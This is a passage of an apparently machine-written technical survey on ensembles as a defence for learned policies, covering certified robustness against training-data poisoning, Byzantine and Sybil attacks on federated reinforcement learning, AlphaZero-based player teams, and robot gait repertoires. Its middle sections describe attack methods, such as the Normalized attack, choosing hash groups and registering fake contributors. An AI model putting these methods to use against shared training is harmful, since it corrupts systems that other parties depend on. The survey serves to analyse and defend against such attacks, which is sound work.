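Liu and colleagues guard against poisoning by adding random noise to every training update. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for hiding whether a particular person's record was in a data set. If the noise hides whether a trajectory was present, then a poisoned trajectory can't have changed the policy much either. In one version of the guarantee, every possible result of training satisfies

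P(result from clean data) ≤ e^ε · P(result from poisoned data) + δ

where ε and δ are small if training is insensitive to the attack. More noise makes ε smaller, and more poisoned trajectories make it larger. This leads to a bound on the expected total reward J:

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J(clean) − bδ)

where b is the highest reward an episode can give. If δ is negligible and ε is 0.5, the ensemble keeps at least 61% of its expected reward. The designers estimate J(clean) by running the policies many times, so they need no tree search. The method works with random environments, continuous actions such as steering angles, and episodes of full length, all of which COPA's reward certificate excludes. The price is that the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence instead of certainty.

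Liu and colleagues also use a majority vote among an ensemble of 50 policies, but the policies don't need separate shares of the data, so one poisoned trajectory may be used to train all of them. The protection comes from noise in the training, and the vote estimates how often such training would lead to each action.

They compared their method with COPA's one-step vote on a smaller data set, using 50 members for each and choosing a noise level at which the two earned similar rewards. For DQN in Freeway, the average tolerance was 58.7 trajectories with noise and 10.1 with separate shares. In Breakout the advantage was much smaller, at 7.6 against 6.6. For C51 in Breakout, noise raised the tolerance from 6.3 to 9.3 but lowered the reward from 330 to 270. Both defences reduced DQN's score in Freeway, from 20.1 without noise to 16.6 with it and 16.4 with separate shares.

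Liu and colleagues' headline comparison makes their improvement over COPA look much larger than it is when measured in trajectories. They report that their method guarantees at least half the Freeway reward with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA, a ratio of about 900. But their data set has only 976 Freeway trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 of them. The 0.008% must refer to COPA's original 121,892 trajectories, or about ten of them, since 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of one trajectory. The improvement in trajectories is therefore roughly sevenfold, and about fivefold for Breakout by the same calculation. Liu and colleagues also count a replaced trajectory as one change, while COPA counts it as two.

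### Fewer members that are harder to corrupt

COPA assumes that a single bad trajectory gives the attacker complete control of a member. If designers could prove that each member resists a few bad trajectories, they could certify the ensemble against much larger attacks. Suppose ten members vote 9 to 1 and the leading action wins ties. The attacker must corrupt five members to change the result. Under COPA's assumption, this takes five bad trajectories, so the ensemble tolerates four. If each member provably withstands any three changes to its share of the data, the attacker needs at least four changes per member, or 20 in total. The ensemble then tolerates 19, more than the 13 that COPA certifies for a 38–12 vote among 50 members.

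*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) applies this idea to classifiers. It computes how many flipped labels each network can withstand and combines the results into a certificate for the vote. When the members were robust, ensembles with few shares achieved stronger guarantees than ensembles with very many, which suggests that designers may not need tiny shares to get a useful tolerance. However, the certificates apply to very wide networks and to attackers who change only labels, whereas someone who poisons a trajectory can also rewrite its observations, actions and rewards.

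## Federated learning: policies trained by separate groups of contributors

COPA measures the size of an attack by the number of poisoned trajectories, which suits a company that buys its training data from outside. When many parties train a policy together, a malicious party can corrupt all of its own data, so it makes more sense to count malicious parties.

In federated reinforcement learning, contributors improve a shared policy without handing over their recordings. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hospitals, which each have too few patient records to learn a good treatment policy alone and may not share them. Car companies with separate fleets could be in the same position.

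Training runs in rounds. A central server sends the policy's weights θ to all n contributors. Contributor i drives with this policy for a while, computes an update gᵢ, which is the direction in which the weights should move to raise the reward, and sends back only that. Under the simplest rule, FedAvg, the server averages the updates and takes a step of size η:

θ ← θ + η(g₁ + … + gₙ)/n

### One bad update among thirty

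When contributors' updates are averaged, a malicious contributor who can guess roughly what the others will send can give the average almost any value. If 29 honest contributors would each raise a certain weight by 1 and the thirtieth sends −59, the average is −1 and the weight moves the wrong way. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that no rule based on a linear combination of the updates, such as averaging, tolerates even one malicious contributor. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, saw the same weakness in image classifiers, where one to three malicious contributors out of 100 could make a shared model mislabel nearly every image that carried their mark.

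Servers can use more robust rules, such as taking the median of the updates for each weight, or dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging (the trimmed mean). FedPG-BR, which Fan, Ma and colleagues designed for reinforcement learning, finds a central update, averages the updates close to it, and corrects the result using experience that the server itself gathers. They proved that training converges if fewer than half of the contributors are faulty.

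Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, found an attack that FedPG-BR does not stop, which they call the Normalized attack. Earlier attacks were designed to move the combined update as far as possible from its honest value, but the altered update could still point in roughly the right direction. The Normalized attack is designed to turn the update away from its honest direction. Each round does little visible damage, but over many rounds the policy drifts towards a poor solution.

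With nine malicious contributors out of 30, this attack cut FedPG-BR's reward on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole from 500 to 101.4. When the attacker could see only the malicious contributors' updates, the reward still fell to 242.6. Nine out of 30 is well below half, but these results don't necessarily contradict the convergence proof. The proof shows only that training approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer help, and a poor policy can be such a point.

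### One policy per group

Fang and colleagues propose dividing the contributors into K non-overlapping groups by hashing their IDs. Each group trains its own policy using any of the rules above. When the system is in use, all K policies receive the same state and a combiner chooses the action. The server still organises every group's training, so it remains a single point of failure.

For discrete actions the combiner is a majority vote. Let x be the action with the most votes at state s when all contributors are honest, let y be the runner-up, and let v(s,x) and v(s,y) be their votes. The first theorem states that the ensemble still chooses x at s when up to n′ contributors are malicious, where

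n′ = ⌊(v(s,x) − v(s,y) − 1{y < x}) / 2⌋

The last term is 1 if y would win a tie and 0 otherwise. This is COPA's one-step formula with contributors in place of trajectories, because a malicious contributor can change at most one group's vote, no matter how much data they falsify or what update they send.

Like COPA's proof, this one works only if training is repeatable, a condition missing from the theorem. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced this kind of ensemble for classifiers, states the condition. Cars that learn on real roads can't replay the same traffic, so for them the guarantee is a comparison between two imaginary training runs in which all chance events are identical.

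### The geometric median

For continuous actions, Fang and colleagues combine the K proposals with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

Φ(s) = argminₐ Σₖ ‖Fₖ(s) − a‖

where Fₖ(s) is the action that policy k proposes. If the action is a single number, this is the ordinary median.

Suppose five policies propose steering angles of −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2 degrees, where negative means left. The median is 0. If an attacker controls the last two policies and makes both steer 40 degrees left, the median moves only to −1, while the average moves to about −16.

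The second theorem limits how far the action can move. If n′ contributors are malicious and n′ is less than K/2, then

‖Φ(s) − Φ′(s)‖ ≤ 2w(K − n′)/(K − 2n′)

where Φ′(s) is the action under attack and w is the largest distance between the honest median and any policy's honest proposal. In the steering example w is 2 degrees, so the bound is 5.3 degrees for one malicious contributor and 12 degrees for two. The proof uses a lemma found in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013), by which a point far from the geometric median must also be far from a fixed share of the proposals. Most proposals haven't changed and lie within w of the old median, so the new median can't be very far from it.

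The bound is looser than necessary when the action is a single number. As long as the corrupted policies are in the minority, the median stays within the range of the honest proposals, so it moves by at most w, the width of that range. This guarantee is still weak if the honest policies disagree. For example, three might steer 15 degrees left to avoid a truck while two steer 15 degrees right. Then w is 30 degrees, and corrupting one of the three can send the car to the other side of the truck.

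### Tests with nine malicious contributors

Fang and colleagues tested the ensemble on three tasks. They divided 30 contributors, nine of them malicious, into five groups. In Cart Pole, the policy earns a point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. Inverted Pendulum is similar, but the force is continuous and the maximum is 1,000. In Lunar Lander, the policy uses four engine commands to land a craft. The attackers used the new attack and four older ones, and they knew every contributor's update and the server's rule for combining them.

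In Cart Pole, the FedPG-BR ensemble earned the full 500 points under the Normalized attack, which had sharply reduced the single shared policy's reward. In Inverted Pendulum, malicious contributors who acted at random cut the reward of a single shared policy trained with the trimmed mean to 152.7, but the ensemble earned 1,000. In Lunar Lander, the Normalized attack cut the reward of a single policy trained with the median rule from 219.3 to −33.3. With a robust rule inside the groups, the ensembles earned about as much under every attack as FedAvg earned when there was no attack.

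Ensembles whose groups used FedAvg, a plain averaging method, stayed vulnerable even though a vote or a geometric median combined their policies. In Inverted Pendulum, averaging the five final actions also made ensembles with robust groups vulnerable.

A trimmed mean also failed as the final combiner. Fang and colleagues attribute this to its treating each coordinate separately, but that can't explain the failure in Inverted Pendulum, where the action is a single force. It more likely failed because trimming removes too little. In the steering example, dropping the highest and lowest angles removes only one of the two corrupted proposals, and the remaining three average about −14 degrees.

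### A proof for two attackers and a test with nine

Five groups can give a margin of at most five votes, so the first theorem covers at most two malicious contributors, and fewer whenever the groups disagree. The second theorem also covers at most two. When Fang and colleagues repeated the Cart Pole test with more contributors, the gap between the proven guarantees and the test results grew.

| Contributors | Groups | Malicious in the test | Most the vote can certify |
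|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 50 | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| 70 | 7 | 21 | 3 |
| 90 | 9 | 27 | 4 |

The theorems would still help if the nine malicious contributors happened to fall into only one or two groups, but this is very unlikely. Fang and colleagues don't report how they were spread, and hashing makes group sizes vary, but equal groups of six give a good idea. The chance that a given group has no malicious member is

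C(21,6)/C(30,6) ≈ 9%

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b contributors from a. Three clean groups, enough to win any vote, would occur in only about one division in 6,500. In nearly every case, then, most of the policies come from groups with at least one malicious member, and nothing in the two theorems prevents all of those policies from being bad.

The good results must therefore come largely from the robust rule inside each group, and the failure of groups using FedAvg supports this. But the robust rule isn't enough alone, since FedPG-BR collapsed when all 30 contributors trained one policy. Dividing the contributors leaves the average share of malicious members in a group at 30%, and Fang and colleagues' results don't explain why it helped so much.

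The ensemble may withstand the attack because an attacker needs to overwhelm three of the five groups. If a robust rule works until half of a group is malicious, nine attackers can defeat the vote only if exactly three land in each of three groups of six, which happens in about 0.6% of random divisions. But FedPG-BR failed with 30% malicious contributors in the undivided test, so a robust rule can fail before half are malicious. The vote may also correct the errors of damaged policies when they occur at different moments, as it corrected errors in the pole-balancing experiments without an attacker. The rewards of the five separate policies would show which explanation is right, but Fang and colleagues report only the ensemble's reward.

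The Cart Pole result with 40% malicious contributors is harder to explain. If the contributors, including 12 attackers, are divided randomly into equal groups, about a third of the possible divisions put at least three attackers in each of three or more groups. The ensemble still earned about as much reward as FedAvg did without an attack. Either the division was favourable or the attacks did less damage than they could have.

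### An attacker who ignores the vote

The Normalized attack was adapted to the server's rule but not to the ensemble, because its objective contains neither the vote nor the geometric median. The published tests don't include an attacker adapted to the ensemble, who would work out which groups he could compromise and make their policies fail together. The tests also cover only attacks that lower overall reward. Fang and colleagues leave targeted attacks, such as making a car speed up only behind trucks with a certain logo, to future work. The theorems do cover targeted attacks, but only by one or two contributors.

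A newer attack, also not designed to defeat a vote, has seriously damaged the same kind of ensemble. Zheng and Chen (2026) tested it in *When to Intervene?* with 30 contributors in five groups of six, including two malicious members in each group. The table shows how many points of reward the attack removed, averaged over three training runs. Acrobot is a task in which the policy swings up a two-jointed arm.

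| Rule | Cart Pole, one policy | Cart Pole, ensemble | Lunar Lander, one policy | Lunar Lander, ensemble | Acrobot, one policy | Acrobot, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPG-BR | 114 | 111 | 288 | 219 | 71 | 195 |
| Median | 43 | 9 | 434 | 176 | 285 | 151 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 66 | 193 | 174 | 313 | 324 |

Grouping reduced the loss in six of the nine comparisons, but it made almost no difference with FedPG-BR on Cart Pole, a combination for which Fang and colleagues had reported a perfect score. Their claim that the ensemble resists all the attacks they considered still stands, but we can infer little from it about other attacks. Two attackers per group were enough here, although four of the six contributors in each group were honest.

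Zheng and Chen's attacker knew neither the server's rule nor the grouping, so an attack designed for the vote might do more damage. The first theorem covers far fewer than ten malicious contributors, so the results don't contradict it.

### How small the groups can be

As with COPA's shares, certifying against more attackers requires more and smaller groups. If a fraction β of n contributors is malicious, even a unanimous vote needs at least 2βn groups, so the average group can have no more than 1/(2β) members. This limit is five members for β = 10% and 1.7 for β = 30%, which is too few for any robust rule to identify an outlying update.

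Very small groups can work when the task is easy and contributors are numerous. Cao and colleagues divided 1,000 contributors into 500 groups of two, and each group trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. With 100 malicious contributors, the researchers could certify correct answers on 81% of the test images. A driving policy trained on only two contributors' experience would probably do much worse.

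Nakada and colleagues measured the trade-off for 100 contributors who each had images of only two of the ten digits. They scored each ensemble by its certified accuracy, summed over increasing numbers of attackers. With hashed groups, the score was 47 for one group, 413 for 20 groups and 19 for 100 groups. The score for 20 groups rose to 853 when every group of five contributors covered all ten digits. The equivalent for cars would be to give every group some contributors from snowy regions.

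In reinforcement learning, small groups also lose some of the benefit of pooling experience. According to Fan, Ma and colleagues' theory, the experience each contributor must gather is proportional to 1/n^(2/3), where n is the number of contributors, so each member of a group of six needs about 2.9 times as much as each of 30 contributors to one policy. Fang and colleagues' ensembles showed no such loss, but Cart Pole and Inverted Pendulum have a maximum score that both an ensemble and a single policy can reach, which could hide a loss. Their test of differing environments was also mild, adding only small random noise to the rewards.

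Contributors can instead stay in one group, with a better rule for combining their updates. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026) does this with a method based on the median of means, which splits data into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. All contributors' experience is used to estimate one set of Q-values, but a single policy again controls the system.

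### Choosing and multiplying identities

Cao and colleagues assign groups by user ID because an ID can't change after registration, so a malicious contributor can't move to another group later. He may still be able to choose his group before registering. If the hash function is public and contributors pick their own IDs, he can try IDs until one hashes to the group he wants. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues test this attack, so its possibility is inferred from how hashing works. The server could prevent it by issuing random IDs or by adding a secret number to the hash.

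The certificates already assume the worst placement, so attackers can't weaken them by choosing their groups. The choice matters when there are more attackers than the certificates cover, as in all the tests with nine attackers. Random placement rarely puts three attackers into each of three groups, but attackers who choose their groups can do this every time. In Nakada and colleagues' tests with 20 groups, ten attackers in separate groups reached half of the votes, while ten placed by hashing reached only 8.7 groups on average.

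Fake identities are a more basic problem, because the certificates count accounts, not people. An attacker who registers at random needs only about four accounts, on average, to get into three of five groups, which is more than either theorem allows. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes registering several fake contributors as simple, and Cao and colleagues point out that one powerful computer can simulate many smartphones. Adding honest contributors doesn't solve this, because an attacker with enough fake identities can overpower any number of them, as *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) observes.

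The survey lists identity checks and limits on how many newcomers may join per round as countermeasures. A car company could probably go further by tying each account to a physical vehicle, which would make fake contributors much more expensive to create.

Even honest contributors can corrupt several groups if they share a source of error. Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, show that an attacker can damage the shared policy by manipulating a contributor's training environment. Fang and colleagues consider such attacks impractical and don't test them, though they note that their theorems hold if each affected contributor counts as malicious. But if cars in all five groups train with the same simulator or road map, a corrupted update to that simulator or map could affect every group, and the certificate for two contributors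 would no longer apply.

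## Chess: a team of players and the problem of choosing among them

A majority vote rejects the right answer when only a few members find it. If one of ten chess players sees a winning sacrifice and the other nine prefer a quiet move, the sacrifice is outvoted. Selecting one player's move can avoid this, provided the combiner can tell which player is right. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Diversifying AI* with a team of players based on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

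### One network, ten players

AlphaZero's neural network reads a position s and gives each move a a probability P(s,a). It also estimates the result, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. A tree search then explores possible continuations in a series of simulations. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = C · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

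Q is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move, N is the number of visits, and C is a factor that grows slowly during the search. The bonus U steers the search towards moves that the network rates as promising but the search has rarely tried. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

All ten players on the team share one network, and an extra input specifies which player is choosing the move, so the same weights can produce different moves for different players. The team trains on the same number of games in total as a single AlphaZero, so the extra players don't require more training compute.

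### Pushing players apart, up to a point

Players trained only to win can end up playing alike, even when they start from different random seeds. *PopGen* (2026) reports an example from a cooperative game in which two partners must meet at one of four landmarks. Of five groups of four policies trained from different seeds, only one covered all four landmarks, and in another all four policies chose the same landmark.

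Zahavy and colleagues therefore reward differences directly. For each player, training tracks an average board ψ, which records how often each piece stands on each square and how long the player keeps the right to castle. Let ψⱼ be the average board most similar to player i's, and d the distance between the two. Player i's diversity reward for a move is

(1 − (d/ℓ₀)³) · φ(s,a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

where φ(s,a) is the board after the move and ℓ₀ is the target distance. The product of φ and ψᵢ − ψⱼ is high when the new board looks more like player i's usual games than like those of its nearest rival. If player i puts a bishop on g2 more often than the rival does, for example, a board with a bishop on g2 adds to the reward.

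The factor in front determines whether the diversity reward pushes the players apart or pulls them together. At half the target distance it is 0.875, so the players move apart. At the target distance it is zero, so only winning is rewarded. At one and a half times the target distance it is about −2.4, which pulls the players back together. The total reward is λ times the result of the game plus (1 − λ) times the diversity reward. Player 0 has λ = 1, so it trains only to win.

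A plain diversity bonus rewards members for differing even when only one option is good. The target distance reduces this problem, but it applies to averages over whole games, so two players can play the opening very differently and still misjudge the same rare endgame.

The players developed different habits. One tended to place its bishop on g2, and another castled later than the rest. In 3,233 standard openings, the team proposed an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each player ran 400 simulations, the number used in training. With 100,000 simulations, the average fell to 1.65, so deeper search made the players choose the same move more often.

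Zahavy and colleagues also tried six ways of choosing each player's training opponents, and none was clearly better than the others. They suggest that elaborate methods of choosing opponents help little in chess because a player who beats strong opponents usually beats weak ones too. The opponents may also have been too similar, since they all came from the same network. In *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026), evolved chess agents lost their individual styles within 7 to 13 generations against opponents that used the same model, and developed distinct styles only against a different engine.

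### Four rules for choosing a player

To solve a puzzle, every player runs its own search. The combiner then picks one player by one of four rules:

- Visits: take the player whose favourite move has the most visits.
- Value: take the player with the highest Q for its best move.
- Lower confidence bound: take the player with the highest Q − U, which marks down moves that the search has explored too little.
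- Value gap: list the players whose best value is within a small margin of the highest, and take the one with the lowest value on that list. The margin is the largest U in any player's search.

Suppose player A rates its best move at 0.62 with a bonus U of 0.05, B rates its best at 0.60 with a bonus of 0.01, and C rates its best at 0.30 with a bonus of 0.01. The value rule picks A. The lower confidence bound picks B, because 0.59 beats 0.57. The value gap rule, with a margin of 0.05, shortlists A and B and also picks B. The last two rules are cautious because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

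Caution doesn't help when a player is confidently wrong. If C rates a losing move at 0.95 with a bonus of 0.01, all three rules that use values pick C, because no other player comes within the margin. The visit rule also picks C if C's search used most of its simulations on that move.

Drawn positions make choosing among players particularly difficult. A player that correctly evaluates a position as a draw reports a value near 0, so any player that wrongly evaluates it as a win will be chosen over it. The physicist Roger Penrose composed a position in which White can draw only by moving the king to a white square. AlphaZero's network evaluated it as a win for White, but after the search AlphaZero evaluated it as a loss.

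Independent errors help a majority vote but can hurt a team that plays the move with the highest estimated value. If each of ten players badly overrated a wrong move in 5% of positions, independently of the others, at least one would do so in about 40% of positions. The team could then choose that player's move over the right move found by another, whereas in a majority vote that player would have only one vote out of ten.

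### What the players found and what the combiner chose

Zahavy and colleagues used five sets of puzzles. The Strategic Test Suite (STS) has 1,088 positions and gives partial credit for good moves that aren't the best. Hard Talkchess has 200 positions that computer chess enthusiasts found difficult for engines. The 560 Lichess puzzles and the 15 in the Challenge set mostly require a sequence of correct moves. The Penrose set has 53 positions, many of them blocked, and the program must classify each as won, drawn or lost.

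The tests used a large team of ten players, with 100 million simulations per player, and a small team of five, with one million each. Player 0 matched or beat AlphaZero on most sets. The table shows how many percentage points the value-gap rule added to player 0's score, and how many more the team would have gained if one correct member were enough.

| Puzzle set | Small team, selection | Small team, any correct member | Large team, selection | Large team, any correct member |
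|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS | +0.9 | +3.6 more | +0.4 | +2.6 more |
| Challenge | +2.2 | +6.9 more | 0 | +11.1 more |
| Penrose | +2.9 | +9.9 more | −0.6 | +4.4 more |
| Hard Talkchess | +11.1 | +9.9 more | +9.2 | +15.8 more |
| Lichess | +7.3 | +19.0 more | +1.7 | +2.5 more |

The paper's wording leaves some doubt about whether the "any correct member" gains are relative to the selected team or to player 0. Unless one of the figures is a misprint, they must be relative to the selected team. If they were relative to player 0, the small team's score on Hard Talkchess would be lower when any member's correct answer counts than when only the selected answer does, which is impossible.

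On this reading, the combiner failed to use many of the solutions the players found. In the Lichess set, the small team's members together solved 26 percentage points more puzzles than player 0, but selection gained only seven of those points. In the Challenge set, the large team's other players solved one or two of the 15 puzzles that player 0 missed, but selection gained nothing from them.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because crediting the team whenever any member is correct also rewards lucky guesses. Ten players who each picked at random among four plausible moves would include a correct one 94% of the time, and no combiner could reliably find it. The Penrose set makes lucky answers even easier. It scores a loss as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1, and a judgement counts as correct if it is within 0.25 of the truth. Any value from 0.25 to 0.75 therefore counts as correct for a drawn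 position.

### Ten searches against one

Both teams used more total search than the single AlphaZero. Each player on the large team ran 100 million simulations per position, for a total of a billion, while AlphaZero ran 100 million. The small team used five times as much search as the AlphaZero it was compared with. Zahavy and colleagues could not give one player more than 100 million simulations because its search tree would not have fitted in memory.

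Only player 0's results are therefore a fair comparison with AlphaZero's. The team made its gains from selection using several times as much computation per decision. Larger teams solved more Lichess puzzles at every search budget, but each player had its own budget, so larger teams again searched more in total.

One control partly addresses this problem. AlphaZero's search breaks ties between moves at random, so one player can search the same position several times and reach different answers. Zahavy and colleagues compared repeated searches by player 0 with searches by different players, and found that the diverse teams solved more puzzles. Extra attempts alone therefore don't explain the whole gain, although one long search might use the same computation better than several short ones.

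Zahavy and colleagues also tried to get the benefit of a team with the computation of a single search. They used the network's initial outputs to choose a player before searching, but this did no better than always using player 0. Switching between players within one search also performed poorly. The team's advantage in puzzles appeared only when every player searched and the combiner chose afterwards.

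### Thirty Elo, fifty Elo

Elo ratings measure playing strength. A player rated D points above an opponent expects to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, with a draw worth half a point, so a lead of 30 Elo means about 54% and a lead of 50 about 57%. The ten players each met AlphaZero in 74 openings that gave one side a large advantage, with both colours and 500 random seeds. Every player used 400 simulations per move, or about a tenth of a second.

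| Team's choice of player | Score against AlphaZero | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 throughout | 54.25% | 29.6 |
| Chosen for each opening by the value-gap rule | 57.18% | 50.3 |
| Best player in each opening, known in hindsight | 58.6% | 60.3 |

All ten players beat AlphaZero, by 21 to 30 Elo. In Atari, by contrast, Lin and colleagues found that ensemble members playing alone usually did worse than a single agent. Sharing weights may explain the difference, since members that shared layers also became individually stronger in the Atari experiments. However, Zahavy and colleagues trained only one large team and one large AlphaZero. Their margin of error accounts for chance in the games but not in training, so a second pair of training runs could give a noticeably different lead.

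The players had different strengths. Player 0 had the best overall score but wasn't the best in any opening. It did well in one line of the Benoni Defence and badly in the Blumenfeld Gambit.

Only the chosen player searched during a match, so here AlphaZero had as much search as the team. The combiner had a different advantage because it ignored the search statistics and chose each player by its earlier results in the same opening against the same opponent. A car company could similarly choose among its policies by testing them on known stretches of road, but the method can't help on a road that no policy has driven.

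The 50 Elo figure is also probably too high because of how the value-gap rule works on match results. For each game, the researchers chose a player by its average in the other 499 games, then scored it on the omitted game. Suppose two players have identical totals over 500 games, but one won the omitted game and the other lost it. Without that game, the winner's average is slightly lower. The rule selects the player with the lower of two nearly equal averages, so it selects the one that won the omitted game.

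The margin for "nearly equal" was 2/500, about the difference one game can make, so the rule affects exactly these close cases. The other three rules, which don't favour the lower average, gave 40 or 41 Elo. This safer estimate puts the gain from selection at about 10 Elo instead of 20.

A separate test avoided the problem by choosing players based on 90 seeds and scoring them on 30 others. The team scored 59.8%, which supports the claim that the players specialise. But this is higher than the 58.6% for perfect hindsight in the main test, so the two sets of matches must have differed in some way, and the scores can't be compared directly.

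### Different seeds and shared weights

Zahavy and colleagues also treated three separately trained AlphaZeros, which differed only in random seed, as a team. It solved more puzzles than one of them alone in all five sets. Three diverse teams combined did considerably better than the three AlphaZeros, which suggests that the diversity reward adds something beyond different seeds. But this compares up to 15 players with three, and more players have more chances to find an answer, so a fair test would use equal numbers of players.

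Training a single network takes a third of the compute needed to train three from different seeds. But the players then share weights, which are a single point of failure, like the shared trunk in the Atari networks. The chess players don't even have separate heads and differ only in the input that identifies them, so changing the player number may not correct a misjudged position. Separate weights would avoid this, though separately trained policies can still share weaknesses, as the Atari policies did.

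### Other ways to choose

One alternative is to decide in advance which member handles which situation. In *Checkmating One, by Using Many*, Helfenstein, Czech and colleagues (2024) trained separate networks for the opening, middlegame and endgame. A fixed rule based on features such as the number of pieces determines which network is used, and only one network runs at a time. When the networks learned from human games, the system was about 122 Elo stronger than a single network used for the whole game.

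The result changed when the networks learned from self-play. When each network trained only on its own phase of the game, the system was about 100 Elo weaker than the single network after ten updates. When one network trained on whole games first and was then specialised for each phase, the system was about 100 Elo stronger. Giving each network only a small share of the data weakened it, as in COPA's defence against poisoning. A fixed rule for choosing a network isn't affected by a network's overconfidence, but the other networks can't correct the chosen network's mistakes.

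A learned selector is another option. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) paired Leela, an engine trained by self-play, with Maia, a network that imitates human players, and used reinforcement learning to train a third network to recognise which of them was better placed to choose the next move. The third network did this better than a chess expert. Such a selector could improve on fixed rules like highest value, but it has the usual weaknesses of a learned combiner.

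Voting can still work when most members are competent. The review *The Composition and Formation of Effective Teams. Computer Science meets Psychology* (2016) describes a proof that, under certain conditions, a voting team of different programs for the board game Go plans better than copies of the strongest one. The method of combining answers matters more on tasks where good answers are harder to identify. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) compared teams of language models on 42 tasks. When a judge chose the best answer, the diverse team beat a team of identical models on 38 tasks and tied on four, but it had no advantage under majority voting.

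### Why hard puzzles are not an attack

People composed or collected most of these puzzles to confuse chess engines in general, without knowing the ten players or the selection rule. The puzzles therefore test unfamiliar situations and give little evidence about an adaptive attacker, who would search for positions in which the chosen player makes a mistake. Under the value rule, an attacker might need to make only one player overconfident. The attacker would also have to reach such a position through legal moves, whereas a puzzle starts from it.

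Zahavy and colleagues' training experiments show why the distinction matters. The small AlphaZero solved about 12% of the Challenge set and 4% of the Penrose set. When it could start practice games from those positions, without seeing the solutions, it solved 76% and 96%. But after practice on the rest of the Penrose set, it still solved only 12% of the original Penrose position and its variations. Training can repair a known weakness in a single policy, so an attacker has reason to look for one that nobody has found yet.

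A program could do that searching. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to generate puzzles. It rewarded positions with a unique and counterintuitive solution, as measured by engines' search statistics. An adaptive test of a chess team could instead reward positions in which some player finds the right move but the combiner picks another. It could then reward positions that fool every player, and check whether an opponent can reach them in a game.

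## Robots: keeping several policies and switching between them

The chess team chose its player by an estimate, so a player that was confidently wrong could take over. A robot can sometimes choose by results instead. It tries one policy from a stored set, called a repertoire, measures how well the task goes, and switches to another if the first one fails. Because only one policy is in control at a time, a repertoire can't prevent the first failure, but it can shorten it.

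### Thirteen thousand gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built a repertoire of gaits for a six-legged robot with 18 motors. They described each gait by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, in steps of a quarter from 0 to 1, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. An optimisation algorithm used a simulation of the undamaged robot to search for the fastest gait for each combination. It tried millions of gaits and kept about 13,000. These are very simple policies, each a rhythm of joint movements set by 36 numbers, and they don't come from reinforcement learning.

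When the robot detects that it has slowed down, it picks a promising gait, walks with it for a few seconds and measures its speed with a depth camera. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the speed of untested gaits from the results of similar tested ones, then updates the map's predictions. Suppose the map predicts 0.32 metres per second for a gait that relies on a missing leg, but the robot reaches only 0.05. The model lowers its prediction for every gait that uses the legs in similar proportions, so one failed trial can rule out many gaits.

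The robot chooses which gait to test next by weighing high predicted speed against high uncertainty. It stops testing when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the highest speed the model still predicts for any gait. For example, if that prediction has fallen to 0.25 metres per second, the robot stops testing once it measures a gait at 0.23 metres per second.

The table shows median speeds in metres per second over 40 runs per condition, next to a standard gait designed by hand.

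| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by trials |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg half its length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds, and about nine runs in ten took between 3 and 16 trials. Cully and colleagues also tested a robot arm with 14 kinds of joint damage. The arm usually needed no more than 10 trials and 30 seconds to find a way to drop a ball into a bin.

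The hand-designed gait is easy to beat because it can't adapt. In a more useful control, a search over the 36 numbers without the map found no working gait. The quick recovery therefore depends on the stored repertoire as well as the search method.

### Five policies from one environment

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to policies trained by reinforcement learning. One network acts as five policies, and an extra input z selects among them, much as the player number did in the chess team. The policies train in a single, unchanged environment, without obstacles or broken motors, so they have to rely on their differences to handle such changes.

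The training reward at each step is

r + α(log q(z|s) − log p(z))

where r is the ordinary reward and α sets the weight of the diversity term. A second network looks at the state s and estimates the probability q that policy z is in control, while p(z) is ⅕, the probability of a blind guess. If the second network is certain and right, the term in brackets is log 5, or about 1.6. If it can't tell the policies apart, the term is zero. A policy earns this bonus only if its total reward is within ε of the best that an ordinary agent achieved, so it gains nothing by being different and bad.

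In a simple navigation task, six policies trained this way took different paths to the goal, while an ordinary agent nearly always went straight, which is the best path unless something blocks it.

Kumar and colleagues then changed the environments of three simulated walking robots by adding an obstacle, pushing a joint or switching off motors. Each of the five policies ran for one episode, and the system kept the one with the highest reward. This did at least as well as a single ordinary policy in all nine combinations of robot and change. Five policies without the bonus also beat the single policy in eight of the nine, so some of the benefit comes from having several policies to choose from. Each result comes from only three training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

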